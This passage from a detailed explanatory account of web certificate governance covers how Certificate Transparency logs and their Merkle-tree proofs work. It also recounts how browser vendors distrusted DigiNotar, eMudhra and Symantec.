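Fewer than a quarter of the cases were misissuance. The totals are a poor measure of danger, since one false certificate for a bank can do more harm than a dozen late filings. CCADB also tells readers to give more weight to the quality of a CA's reports than to their number.

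The reports still depend on a CA's honesty and on people with time to question it. According to Wilson, there were roughly 160 incidents in the year to mid-2025. Some CAs revoked certificates late because complaints had gone to the wrong place, sometimes to an outdated contact address on file. Mozilla planned to respond faster to new reports and ask more follow-up questions, which suggests it had not been pressing CAs hard enough. The guidelines encourage but don't require auditors to check whether a CA's reports are accurate and its fixes adequate.

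### How a certificate reaches the public logs

Certificate Transparency supplies evidence that doesn't depend on the CA's own account. Google developed it after a 2011 break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar. transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains the process, which works like this for a new bank.example certificate:

1. The bank requests a certificate, and the CA checks that the bank controls the domain.
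2. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The logs' replies will go inside the final certificate, so the CA needs something to log before that certificate exists.
3. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, together with the chain of certificates leading to a root. To keep out junk, a log accepts only chains that end at a root on its own list.
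4. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
5. The CA puts the timestamps in the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the bank, which installs it as usual.
6. When a customer connects, the browser verifies the timestamps. It already has the logs' public keys, so it doesn't need to contact them.

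Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate to have timestamps from two logs if it is valid for up to 180 days and from three if it is valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome shows an error if a certificate does not meet these requirements.

The timestamp is a compromise for speed, as Eric Rescorla, formerly of Mozilla, explains in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023). If a log published a new batch once a day and the CA had to wait for proof that the certificate was in it, websites would wait 12 hours on average for certificates they were used to getting within seconds.

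### Checking what a log contains

A log must let outsiders check that a certificate is in it and that nobody has removed or changed older entries. It does this with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data of any length. Changing even one character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing step until one hash is left, then signs and publishes that hash.

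```
               top
           /         \
         m             n
       /   \         /   \
      i     j       k     l
     / \   / \     / \   / \
    a   b c   d   e   f g   h
    1   2 3   4   5   6 7   8
```

If the bank's certificate is number 3, the log can prove that the tree contains it by sending only the hashes d, i and n. This is an inclusion proof, and anyone with the certificate can check it:

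1. Hash the certificate to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get j.
3. Hash i and j together to get m.
4. Hash m and n together, and compare the result with the top hash that the log signed.

A match shows that certificate 3 is in the tree, and the person checking never needs to see the other seven. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash. Eight entries (2³) need three hashes, and about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) need thirty. Logs use 32-byte hashes, so thirty of them total less than a kilobyte. According to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), a public discussion, one real log had reached 1.25 billion entries, which requires up to 31 hashes.

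A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the top hash when the log held six certificates. That was the hash of m and k, since l didn't exist yet. After the log grows to eight certificates, it sends k, l and m. The checker hashes m and k together, which must give the saved top hash. The checker then hashes k and l to get n, and hashes m and n together, which must give the new top hash. If the log had deleted or altered any of the first six certificates, no set of hashes could pass both checks.

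Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* defines both proofs and shows that a consistency proof is also short, with at most 31 hashes for a billion entries. Browsers still follow the original version of the standard, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, but that version uses the same kind of tree.

### Finding a certificate nobody requested

The logs hold billions of entries, so the bank can subscribe to a monitor, a service that downloads new entries and searches them for the bank's domain. The bank compares each certificate the monitor reports with the ones it ordered. If it doesn't recognize a certificate, the bank can ask the CA to revoke it and open a public incident report.

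Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, found a fault at Let's Encrypt through the logs, which appeared to show that it had issued two certificates with the same serial number. Let's Encrypt might have issued only one, but it couldn't prove that, so the programs treated the precertificate as evidence of a real certificate. As Ayer explains on his blog, agwa.name, Let's Encrypt had to revoke the certificate, publish an incident report, and have the case mentioned in its next audit statement.

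Logging helps only if someone responds to the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without authorization from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a domain name lookup service at that address. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Cloudflare reported no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

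The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare took more than 18 months to notice them, even though it runs both a log and a monitor. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review every alert, so it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two of their reports before its team saw a third on a mailing list.

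Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged the certificates. Most software that uses the encrypted version of the lookup service doesn't check for timestamps, so it would have accepted unlogged certificates if it trusted Fina.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google introduced the requirement in stages, so that Chrome wouldn't suddenly reject much of the web. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) describes the early steps. In 2015 Chrome began to require logging for new extended validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the legal identity of the website's owner. Google then extended the requirement to all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued test certificates for domains it didn't own. From July 2018, Chrome required logging for certificates that any CA had issued after April of that year.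 Apple then required logging for certificates issued from October 15, 2018.

Mozilla took much longer. Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* that Firefox 135 would require two timestamps for certificates from CAs on Mozilla's list. Firefox for Android did the same from version 145. Websites already had to satisfy Chrome and Safari, so few had to change anything.

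Until 2026, Chrome rejected unlogged certificates, but Google's root program rules didn't prohibit CAs from issuing them. A CA could therefore keep a certificate out of the logs and use it against other software. Since June 15, 2026, Google has required CAs to log every website precertificate in at least one approved log before issuing the certificate. A CA that secretly skips this step now risks removal from Chrome's root program, even if the certificate is meant for software that never checks timestamps.

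The new rule applies only to CAs that Chrome trusts, and Fina isn't one of them. Firefox's checks don't cover roots that users install themselves, so the logs would not reveal interception like Kazakhstan's, which relied on people installing the state's root.

### When a log breaks its promise

A timestamp shows that a log promised to publish a certificate, but not that it did so. A dishonest CA working with two dishonest logs could issue a certificate that Chrome accepts and the bank never sees. The logs would sign the timestamps but leave the certificate out of their trees. A log could also show different trees to different people, each with valid proofs. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to trust each log.

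Browsers could ask a log for an inclusion proof, which shows that a certificate is in the log, but a new certificate might not have been added yet, and a dishonest operator could always make a false certificate look new. The request would also tell the operator which website the user was visiting. Educated Guesswork reports that no major browser checks these proofs by default. Chrome instead tests a small share of connections to see whether Google already knows about the timestamps that logs issued for the certificates. An attack on a few people might escape this test, and an attacker who controls the network could block the report to Google.

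Rescorla concludes that browsers use the logs only as extra signers, which makes much of the complicated tree unnecessary. When Jeremy Rowley asked how Mozilla had answered this criticism, Keeler said she didn't fundamentally disagree with it but still considered the system useful. Pierre Barre, who has built a log, replied that a verifiable log keeps its value even if browsers trust the timestamps and never check the proofs. He suggested that a log receiving a certificate with other logs' timestamps could verify that the certificate is in their trees. Even without such checks, the logs expose careless CAs, which are far more common than conspiracies between CAs and log operators. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed new format, would put the inclusion proof in the certificate itself, so the browser wouldn't have to rely on a log's promise to include it.

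The log failures recorded so far look mostly accidental. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, a log signed a timestamp for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Such a small error can ruin a log because its operator can't correct an old entry without changing the hashes above it.

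A certificate with timestamps from several logs can remain trusted if one log fails. When DigiCert proposed shutting down its overgrown log in 2025, Ayer suggested closing it to new entries but keeping it online until every certificate in it had expired, so that the old timestamps would still count. Google now also accepts a newer type of log that must add entries within one minute, which leaves less time for something to go wrong between issuing a timestamp and adding the entry.

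### Who approves the log operators

Browser vendors choose the logs much as they choose CAs. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires a new operator to apply on a public issue tracker and to declare that it is independent of existing operators. Google tests, both before and after approval, whether the log stays online and shows the same tree from every point of view. It can still remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

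Firefox takes its list of Certificate Transparency logs from Google, while Apple keeps its own. In 2019 Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that Google and Apple both relied on the same five operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. By 2023 Chrome had added only one more, TrustAsia. All six except Cloudflare are CAs or related to one. A CA can use its own log for one of a certificate's timestamps, but Chrome requires at least one from another operator.

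Separate lists of approved logs can also cause legitimate certificates to fail. Ayer describes on agwa.name how some CAs used new DigiCert logs that Chrome had approved and Apple had not. Their certificates worked in Chrome but failed on Apple's devices, although the CAs could have used logs that both vendors accepted.

### Privacy and cost

Publishing every certificate also reveals the server names it contains. A certificate for a server called new-product.bank.example could reveal a secret project or show an attacker where to look. Defenders of logging answer that an organization can run a private CA for its internal servers and install that CA's root on its own devices, since browsers don't require timestamps for certificates issued under such a root. It can also buy a wildcard certificate for *.bank.example, which covers every server directly under that name without listing any. Firefox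 lets administrators exempt internal domains from the timestamp check, but this no longer keeps the names secret if the certificates come from a CA that Chrome trusts, because that CA must log them.

CAs also disliked logging because, as Educated Guesswork points out, it made extra work for them and gave them nothing to sell. Logging its own certificates didn't protect a CA's customers from a false certificate issued by a competitor. That is an argument for making logging compulsory, since a website benefits only if every CA that could impersonate it has to take part. Google reduced the burden by letting other organizations run the logs and by using timestamps to avoid delays.

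Much of the burden has moved to the organizations that run logs and monitors. The logs that Google tracked grew from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion in 2019, and SSLMate's copy of all the logs takes up 51 terabytes. A few organizations run the logs for free, and *CT (Certificate Transparency)*, a technical guide, warns that if they all stopped, no publicly trusted CA could issue certificates. Google now says CAs should contribute to the health and diversity of the log system, but it doesn't require them to.

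## Removing an authority in an emergency

Once an attacker can forge certificates, a root program can't spend months asking questions and collecting comments. Browser vendors have faced several such emergencies, including at the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 and the Indian CA eMudhra in October 2026. An intruder issued hundreds of false certificates from DigiNotar's servers, and someone used one against many people in Iran. eMudhra had generated eight private keys so badly that anyone could work them out, though no known attack has used them.

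### DigiNotar hides a break-in

Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the DigiNotar case and published an interim report in September 2011 and a final one, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. The main events, all in 2011, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | An intruder controls web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network |
| July 10 | The intruder issues a false certificate for *.google.com, which covers Gmail |
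| July 19 | DigiNotar discovers the intrusion and begins revoking the false certificates it can find |
| August 4 | Heavy use of the Google certificate begins in Iran |
| August 27–28 | A Gmail user in Iran asks on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate; Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announce that they are withdrawing trust |
| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its own trust |
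| September 9 | Apple releases its block for Macs |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept quiet for almost six weeks. The certificates it revoked in July included some for Mozilla's add-ons site, but it didn't tell Mozilla. The warning came instead from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list and showed the false Gmail page as secure.

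Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. It found that all of DigiNotar's CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were stored on the same servers, so nobody could be sure that Fox-IT had found every false certificate.

Revocation was unreliable because DigiNotar's server reported a certificate as "good" unless it was on the company's list of revoked certificates. When a browser checked a false certificate that DigiNotar had no record of, the certificate would therefore pass. On September 1, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates that the company knew it had issued.

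Fox-IT also used the server's records to estimate the number of victims. Browsers that received the false Google certificate had sent requests to check whether it was still valid, and these came from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. Fox-IT warned that the interceptors could have captured login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, and used them to read victims' email without a password.

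### The Dutch government's exemption

Dutch ministries, municipalities and the tax service used DigiNotar's certificates on their websites and for automatic exchanges between computers. When a certificate is rejected, a person using a browser may see a warning, but an automatic exchange stops. DigiNotar had issued many of these certificates under the Dutch state's root, from systems the government at first believed the intruder hadn't reached.

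At the government's request, Mozilla initially exempted DigiNotar's certificates under the state's root and blocked the rest. Chrome made the same exception. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder with administrator rights on the server that issued the government's certificates. It found no proof of a false government certificate, but it couldn't rule one out. In the early hours of September 3, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government no longer trusted DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. Google and Mozilla then dropped their exemptions.

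The exemption had lasted only days, but it relied on an assurance that nobody had yet tested. Microsoft instead prepared an update that blocked all of DigiNotar's certificates and, again at the government's request, delayed its release in the Netherlands for a week while officials replaced their certificates. The delay kept services running but left Dutch Windows users exposed for longer than users elsewhere.

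In 2011, vendors mostly delivered their blocks as software updates, so Firefox users weren't protected until they installed a new version. Chrome and Firefox now avoid that delay by downloading block lists in the background, called CRLSets and OneCRL respectively. Mozilla introduced OneCRL in 2015, mainly to block intermediate certificates.

### How eMudhra came to have guessable keys

eMudhra applied to Mozilla in 2018. As MK recounts in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* (2026), the company pointed to its work for the Indian tax authorities, the army and Digital India, a government campaign to put public services online. This was good evidence of demand for its certificates, but no guide to how carefully it would generate keys seven years later.

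On April 30, 2025, eMudhra held a ceremony to generate keys for 24 intermediate CAs. According to Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026), eMudhra wrapped the keys (encrypted them for storage or transfer) and then unwrapped them. A flaw in this step produced a second, weak set of keys alongside the intended ones, and eMudhra used the weak keys in eight intermediate certificates, six for issuing website certificates and two for signing software.

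The private key in this type of cryptography is a number, d. The matching public key is a point on a curve, which anyone who knows d can calculate by adding together d copies of a fixed, public starting point, G. If d is a random 384-bit number, nobody knows a practical way to calculate it from the public key. But the researcher Scott Helme pointed out in a blog post that one of eMudhra's private keys was the number four (cited in Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). An attacker could find that key by calculating G, 2G, 3G and 4G and comparing each with the public key in the certificate. Even the strongest of the eight keys had only about 8 bits of randomness, which leaves at most 256 numbers to try.

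eMudhra may have missed a chance to find the fault within weeks. On June 3, 2025, Sectigo emailed the company that the signatures on the revocation lists of six eMudhra intermediates didn't verify. eMudhra's mail system quarantined the message, so Sectigo opened a public report two days later, on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). eMudhra published corrected lists on June 6 and explained, in a companion report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), that it had signed the old ones with the wrong private key. These were possibly the same six website intermediates, which Sectigo had cross-signed and for which two sets of keys existed. If so, asking why there was a second key might have exposed the weak ones 16 months earlier.

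### Three days in October 2026

An outside researcher who goes by Wayne discovered the fault by looking at the keys. Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the signatures to the root programs. Anyone could check the signatures against the public keys in the certificates, so the vendors could confirm that the keys were compromised without relying on Wayne's word or waiting for eMudhra's.

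| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 18:05 UTC | Google receives the report and blocks the keys in Chrome the same day |
| October 17, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives it |
| October 17, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| October 19 | Apple blocks the certificates; the maintainers of other root lists receive a private warning |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks the certificates; the vendors go public; Mozilla removes eMudhra's root from the list that others copy |
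| October 22 | eMudhra announces that it is leaving the business |
| October 23 | Apple blocks the root as well |

Firefox's block took less than three hours and required no update or restart. eMudhra says it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of discovering the problem. These times come from Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and from Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's notice to its mailing list.

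The response was far quicker than in 2011, but discovery took longer. Seven weeks passed between the first false DigiNotar certificate and the post on Google's forum, whereas eMudhra's weak keys were in public certificates for more than 17 months.

### What the logs could rule out

Anyone who looked could have found the keys, so the vendors also had to ask whether an attacker had found them before Wayne did. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, reports that the Certificate Transparency logs contained no certificates issued from the weak intermediates in that period. Current versions of the major browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an attacker could not have used a secret one against them. The logs are much better evidence than Fox-IT had in 2011, when investigators relied on records from a server that an intruder had controlled.

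But software that doesn't check for logging could still have accepted a secret certificate. Cisco Talos had seen no malicious use of the certificates by October 21, but a forgery used against a few targets could easily escape notice. Talos expected software such as VPN programs, which people use to reach private networks, to need updates.

### Software that copies the lists

Mozilla's block protected Firefox, but much other software uses a copy of Mozilla's root list without downloading OneCRL, and often ignores revocation too. Mozilla therefore removed the root above the weak intermediates from its NSS code library, although Firefox no longer needed the change. Jackson warned that users of other software would be unable to reach some servers until those servers switched to new certificates.

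Each copy then had to be fixed separately. The incident website lists fixes for Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and other versions of Linux, and for programming tools such as Node.js and Python. Fixes for FreeBSD, another operating system, and Bun, an alternative to Node.js, were still pending when the list was compiled.

The programming language Go needed a different remedy because it has its own code for checking certificates. Its maintainers added the eight public keys to a deny list in that code. Go builds this code into each program, so developers also had to rebuild and redistribute their programs with the new version. Docker and Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their servers, are written in Go.

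Even Apple's block didn't cover every program on the Mac. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains that command-line tools such as curl and git, which fetch files and code, read a separate file of root certificates and check neither Apple's block nor revocation data. Apple promised to fix this in a later update. Until then, administrators who wanted protection had to edit the file by hand.

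### Blocking a key, a certificate or a root

Google blocked the weak keys, which made every certificate containing one of them useless in Chrome. Sectigo's cross-signatures had given each of the six website intermediates a second certificate that led to a different root. Apple blocked individual certificates, so it had to list 12. Apple's method works equally well if the list is complete, but blocking a key also blocks any certificate missing from the list.

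Removing a root is cruder, and here it could even fail. On a Mac, deleting eMudhra's root from the separate file left the path through Sectigo's old root open. An administrator could delete that root too, but this would cut off sites whose certificates depend on it through sound intermediates. Software that can record only whether it trusts a root may have no other option, though. Jackson advised the maintainers of other lists to block the intermediates if they could and otherwise to consider removing the roots. Those whose software reliably checks revocation, and rejects a certificate when the check fails, did not need to act.

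A wider block causes more disruption. In *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), eMudhra told the Indian news agency IANS that it had issued no website certificates from the affected CAs, so blocking only those CAs should not have taken any site offline. Yet users reported to Mozilla that two Indian government sites, one of them for registering small businesses, would no longer load, and Mozilla's staff filed the reports under the eMudhra case. The wider measures are the more likely cause. Indian officials called the effects limited and temporary, according to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026), and the electronics ministry opened an investigation.

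Browser vendors had to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued, rather than block only the known false ones, because the intruder had reached all its CA servers and nobody had a full list of the false certificates. Removing DigiNotar's root wasn't enough, because some of its certificates chained to the Dutch state's root, and Mozilla had to write special code to reject them.

### Acting before the cause is known

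A vendor can block a compromised key without knowing how it was compromised. Wayne's signatures proved that someone outside eMudhra could use its keys, whether a thief had stolen them or a machine had generated them badly. The vendors had nothing to gain by waiting for eMudhra's explanation, especially as no website was using the certificates.

The cause matters much more for deciding what else to distrust. A fault in one ceremony might affect only the keys made that day, while a general weakness in how eMudhra handled keys could endanger all its certificates. Google kept eMudhra's other root in Chrome while it asked about this. This spared the root's existing customers, but Google also relied for some weeks on a company that had just failed at one of a CA's most basic tasks. The Dutch government got the same kind of decision wrong with its 2011 exemption, when it vouched for one part of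 DigiNotar before anyone had established how far the intruder had got.

### Whom to tell first

The vendors warned the maintainers of other root lists on October 19, two days after protecting most of their own users and a day before telling the public. This meant many maintainers could release fixes on the day of the announcement or soon after. But every additional recipient of a private warning might leak it, and this secret was unusually fragile because anyone told that the keys were weak could find them from the public certificates within seconds.

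The blocks themselves could also have tipped off attackers. Firefox's list is public, so an attacker watching it could have seen the new entries on October 17 and examined the certificates. Go's maintainers disclosed as little as they could. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) notes that they released the deny list as an urgent security fix and cited only "specific security concerns around their operation".

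Jackson didn't give the cause in Mozilla's notice either. Nine minutes later Arvid Vermote, of the CA GlobalSign, asked what had happened and whether other CAs might be vulnerable too. While the cause stayed secret, a CA with the same equipment or procedure couldn't check its own keys, because it didn't know what to look for. The incident website, dated the same day, gave the answer.

Telling the other maintainers before the public was probably right. The keys had been exposed for more than 17 months, so one more day of silence added little danger, while an announcement without fixes would have given attackers instructions for targeting unpatched software. The two-day wait before the private warning was the weaker part of the plan, because it left people who depended on copies of Mozilla's list exposed after Chrome and Firefox users were safe.

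### eMudhra's exit and the open inquiry

eMudhra (2026) announced on October 22 that its board had decided to withdraw voluntarily from the global website certificate business. The company said this business brought in about 1% of its revenue and no longer justified the cost and attention. Its chairman maintained that it had handled the incident diligently and that nobody had broken into its systems. That may be true, but no break-in was necessary when the private keys could be worked out from published certificates. Investors took the affair more seriously than 1% of revenue would suggest, and Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* reported that the shares fell 20% that day.

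Doubts about eMudhra's other keys remained after it left the business. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google said the company had not answered questions about its key handling in a way that convincingly showed the risk was confined to the known weak keys. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root if their earliest log timestamp was later than November 16, 2026, and continue to accept older ones. Google reserved the right to remove the root sooner if it learned of further risk.

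iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported in November that eight more of the company's CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft was withdrawing its trust. Mozilla's public inquiry, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, was still open on November 10, and two requests for information had gone unanswered for more than two weeks. The vendors' usual threat of removal has little force against a CA that has already decided to leave, so eMudhra has less reason than before to explain what went wrong.

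## Removing an authority in stages after repeated failures

Browser vendors could block eMudhra's weak keys at once because no website relied on them. It is harder to remove a CA that has many customers and no stolen keys but keeps breaking the rules. Each fault may be too small to justify cutting off the CA's customers, while the whole record suggests that the CA would handle a serious fault badly. Browser vendors have responded by withdrawing trust in stages, an approach they developed while removing Symantec in 2017 and 2018. Google used a simpler method on Entrust in 2024, and on Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025.

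### Symantec's test certificates

Symantec, an American security company, owned several of the oldest CAs and sold certificates under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec called it a test certificate and reported 23 such certificates, for domains belonging to five organizations.

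Google then found several more certificates in a few minutes by searching the Certificate Transparency logs, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of the company's failures, dates the practice back to 2009.

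A test certificate for a real domain works like any other, so an employee with the private key could have impersonated google.com. Some staff could use old tools to request certificates that nobody reviewed. The certificates for unregistered domains were less dangerous, and the rules allowed them until April 2014, but Symantec kept issuing them after that. Symantec fired three employees.

Sleevi was also concerned that Symantec couldn't establish the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Google kept Symantec's roots in Chrome but required the company to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016. Browsers later used that date to decide which certificates to reject first.

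### The partners Symantec barely supervised

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer reported more suspicious Symantec certificates on Mozilla's mailing list. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates under its own intermediates. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. Investigators confirmed 127 faulty certificates. Some named domains that nobody had validated, and others had typing errors or the word "test" in place of an organization's details.

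Symantec relied on its partners' audits to find such problems. But CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, and Symantec hadn't noticed. Another partner, Certisur, had no audit against the Baseline Requirements. The auditor of a third, Certsuperior, reported that poorly trained staff were issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec had that network repaired but didn't recheck the certificates issued before the repair.

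Symantec had been just as patient with UniCredit, which ran its own intermediate under Symantec's root. UniCredit issued faulty certificates for months without the required audit. Symantec told it to stop, but revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another certificate.

Mozilla also acknowledged points in Symantec's favor. Its investigator called the closure of the partner program "swift and comprehensive" and dropped an allegation about an insecure ordering system for lack of evidence. In April, *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017) rated six of the remaining issues as major, two as intermediate and four as minor.

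### 127 certificates or 30,000

On March 23, 2017, Google announced that the problem had grown from 127 certificates to "at least 30,000". Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading", and said that the true number was 127 and that no consumer had been harmed. The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces Symantec's statement.

Google's number seems to come from the partners' output. In *Questions for Symantec*, an exchange on Mozilla's list, the company gave the number of active certificates that each partner had issued:

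| Partner | Active certificates |
|---|---|
| CertiSign | 13,521 |
| CrossCert | 10,603 |
| CertSuperior | 4,430 |
| CertiSur | 2,935 |
| Total | 31,489 |

Nobody had shown that all these certificates were faulty, and Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* fairly criticizes Google for not saying "potentially". But Symantec's figure of 127 counted only confirmed cases. Symantec promised to recheck all of CrossCert's certificates. For the other partners, it looked for faults in the partners' own records, which Mozilla doubted were reliable. A CA should be able to show that it checked each applicant, and Symantec could not do so convincingly for thousands of certificates.

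### Why Google didn't remove Symantec at once

In January 2015 Symantec's brands accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates, though their share had fallen by 2017. They accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data, a figure that busy websites inflate. Symantec claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions.

*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduced Google's original proposal, which gave several reasons against immediate removal. Website owners would have to buy new certificates without time to compare certificate authorities. Visitors would see so many warnings that they might learn to ignore them. If only one browser acted, people would blame that browser. Some sites also needed Symantec's roots to reach old devices, which recognized few others.

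Google proposed three measures instead:

- Chrome would stop showing the special indicator for Symantec's extended validation certificates for at least a year.
- Chrome would accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less.
- Over six releases, Chrome would lower the longest lifetime it accepted for existing certificates from 33 months to nine, so that owners had to replace them.

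The nine-month limit would also have made Symantec easier to remove later, because every customer could have moved to another CA within nine months as their certificates expired.

Symantec replied in April that Google had underestimated the disruption. Some of its customers had built devices and phone apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, and replacing those certificates would break them until someone rewrote the software. Others would need months or years just to plan a move, because nobody had recorded where they used certificates. Symantec added that large companies seldom let employees discuss such matters in public, so the debate had neglected these companies.

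As an alternative, Symantec offered outside audits of its extended validation certificates and its partners' work, quarterly audits of its own operations, and three-month certificates for customers who wanted them. Richard Wang of WoSign supported Symantec, writing that his company had spent nearly six months replacing certificates after browsers distrusted it.

One participant on Mozilla's list was unimpressed by what amounted to "more audits" and a promise to improve. They pointed out that devices could keep using the old roots privately after browsers had removed them, while Symantec issued website certificates from new roots. Most of the devices Symantec had cited would then be unaffected. Servers that handled both browsers and such devices would still be hard to move, but there were probably few of them.

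### The negotiated schedule

Google published its final plan on July 27, 2017, after consulting Symantec, Mozilla and the public. It was stricter than the March proposal, because it ended trust in all certificates from Symantec's existing systems. An independent CA would run new systems for Symantec's customers from December 1, 2017, while Symantec rebuilt its own. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then rejected certificates from the old systems in three groups:

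| Date of issue | Rejected from |
|---|---|
| After December 1, 2017 | Chrome 65 (March 2018) |
| Before June 1, 2016 | Chrome 66 (April 2018) |
| All others | Chrome 70 (October 2018) |

Of the certificates already issued, those from before June 2016 were the riskiest, because Symantec had not been required to log them all and outsiders couldn't tell how many were faulty. Google had proposed to start rejecting them in August 2017, and Mozilla had suggested December 1. Google settled on April 2018, partly because many companies avoid changing their systems around the end of the year.

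Alex Gaynor objected on Mozilla's list that companies with such a freeze could replace their certificates before it began, and argued that a CA should not gain from drawing out the process. David Ross recalled that browsers had removed DigiNotar abruptly and "the world did not end". Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had mainly served one country. J.C. Jones also wanted to move faster, but concluded that Firefox would achieve little on its own while Chrome's much larger audience remained exposed. Mozilla followed Google's timetable.

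Symantec chose DigiCert to run the new systems, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business. On August 2, Symantec (2017) announced a price of about $950 million in cash and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares. The companies completed the sale on October 31 (Kerner, 2017, *DigiCert Completes Symantec Website Security Acquisition*). DigiCert (2017) promised to replace the affected certificates for free.

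### Two websites under the schedule

Suppose old.example bought a three-year Symantec certificate on March 1, 2016, and new.example bought one on September 1, 2016. This is when each would stop working if its owner did nothing:

| Software | old.example | new.example |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | April 2018 | From October 2018 |
| Firefox | May 2018 | December 2018 |
| Apple's products, as planned | Summer 2018 | Autumn 2018 |
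| Edge on Windows 10 | March 2019, on expiry | September 2019, on expiry |

Apple's dates come from Comodo SSL Store's *Apple announces plan to distrust Symantec CA Brand SSL certificates*, and they apply to new.example if its certificate is in an approved log.

Chrome would stop trusting both certificates about ten months before they expired. If the owner of old.example got a replacement from Symantec's old systems in November 2017, Chrome 66 would accept it because it was dated after June 2016, but Chrome 70 would reject it, and the owner would have to replace the certificate a second time. A certificate from another trusted CA, or from DigiCert's new systems after December 1, would avoid the second replacement.

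Under Google's March proposal, Chrome would have rejected both sites' certificates at the same time. Each was valid for three years, or 1,095 days, and Chrome 59, the first release in that schedule, would have accepted at most 1,023. The final plan followed the risk more closely, since it gave new.example extra time because Symantec had been required to log that site's certificate.

Many website owners still delayed replacing their certificates. The first stage affected fewer than 0.15% of websites in Firefox, but that summer SecurityWeek (2018) reported that about 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates due to fail in the second. Shortly before the deadline, the figure was still well over 1%, according to Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. Mozilla therefore postponed the last stage from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, although it acknowledged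 that the delay increased the risk to users. Google kept to its October date but applied the change to a small share of Chrome users first, then extended it to everyone over several weeks.

### Accepting old certificates and rejecting new ones

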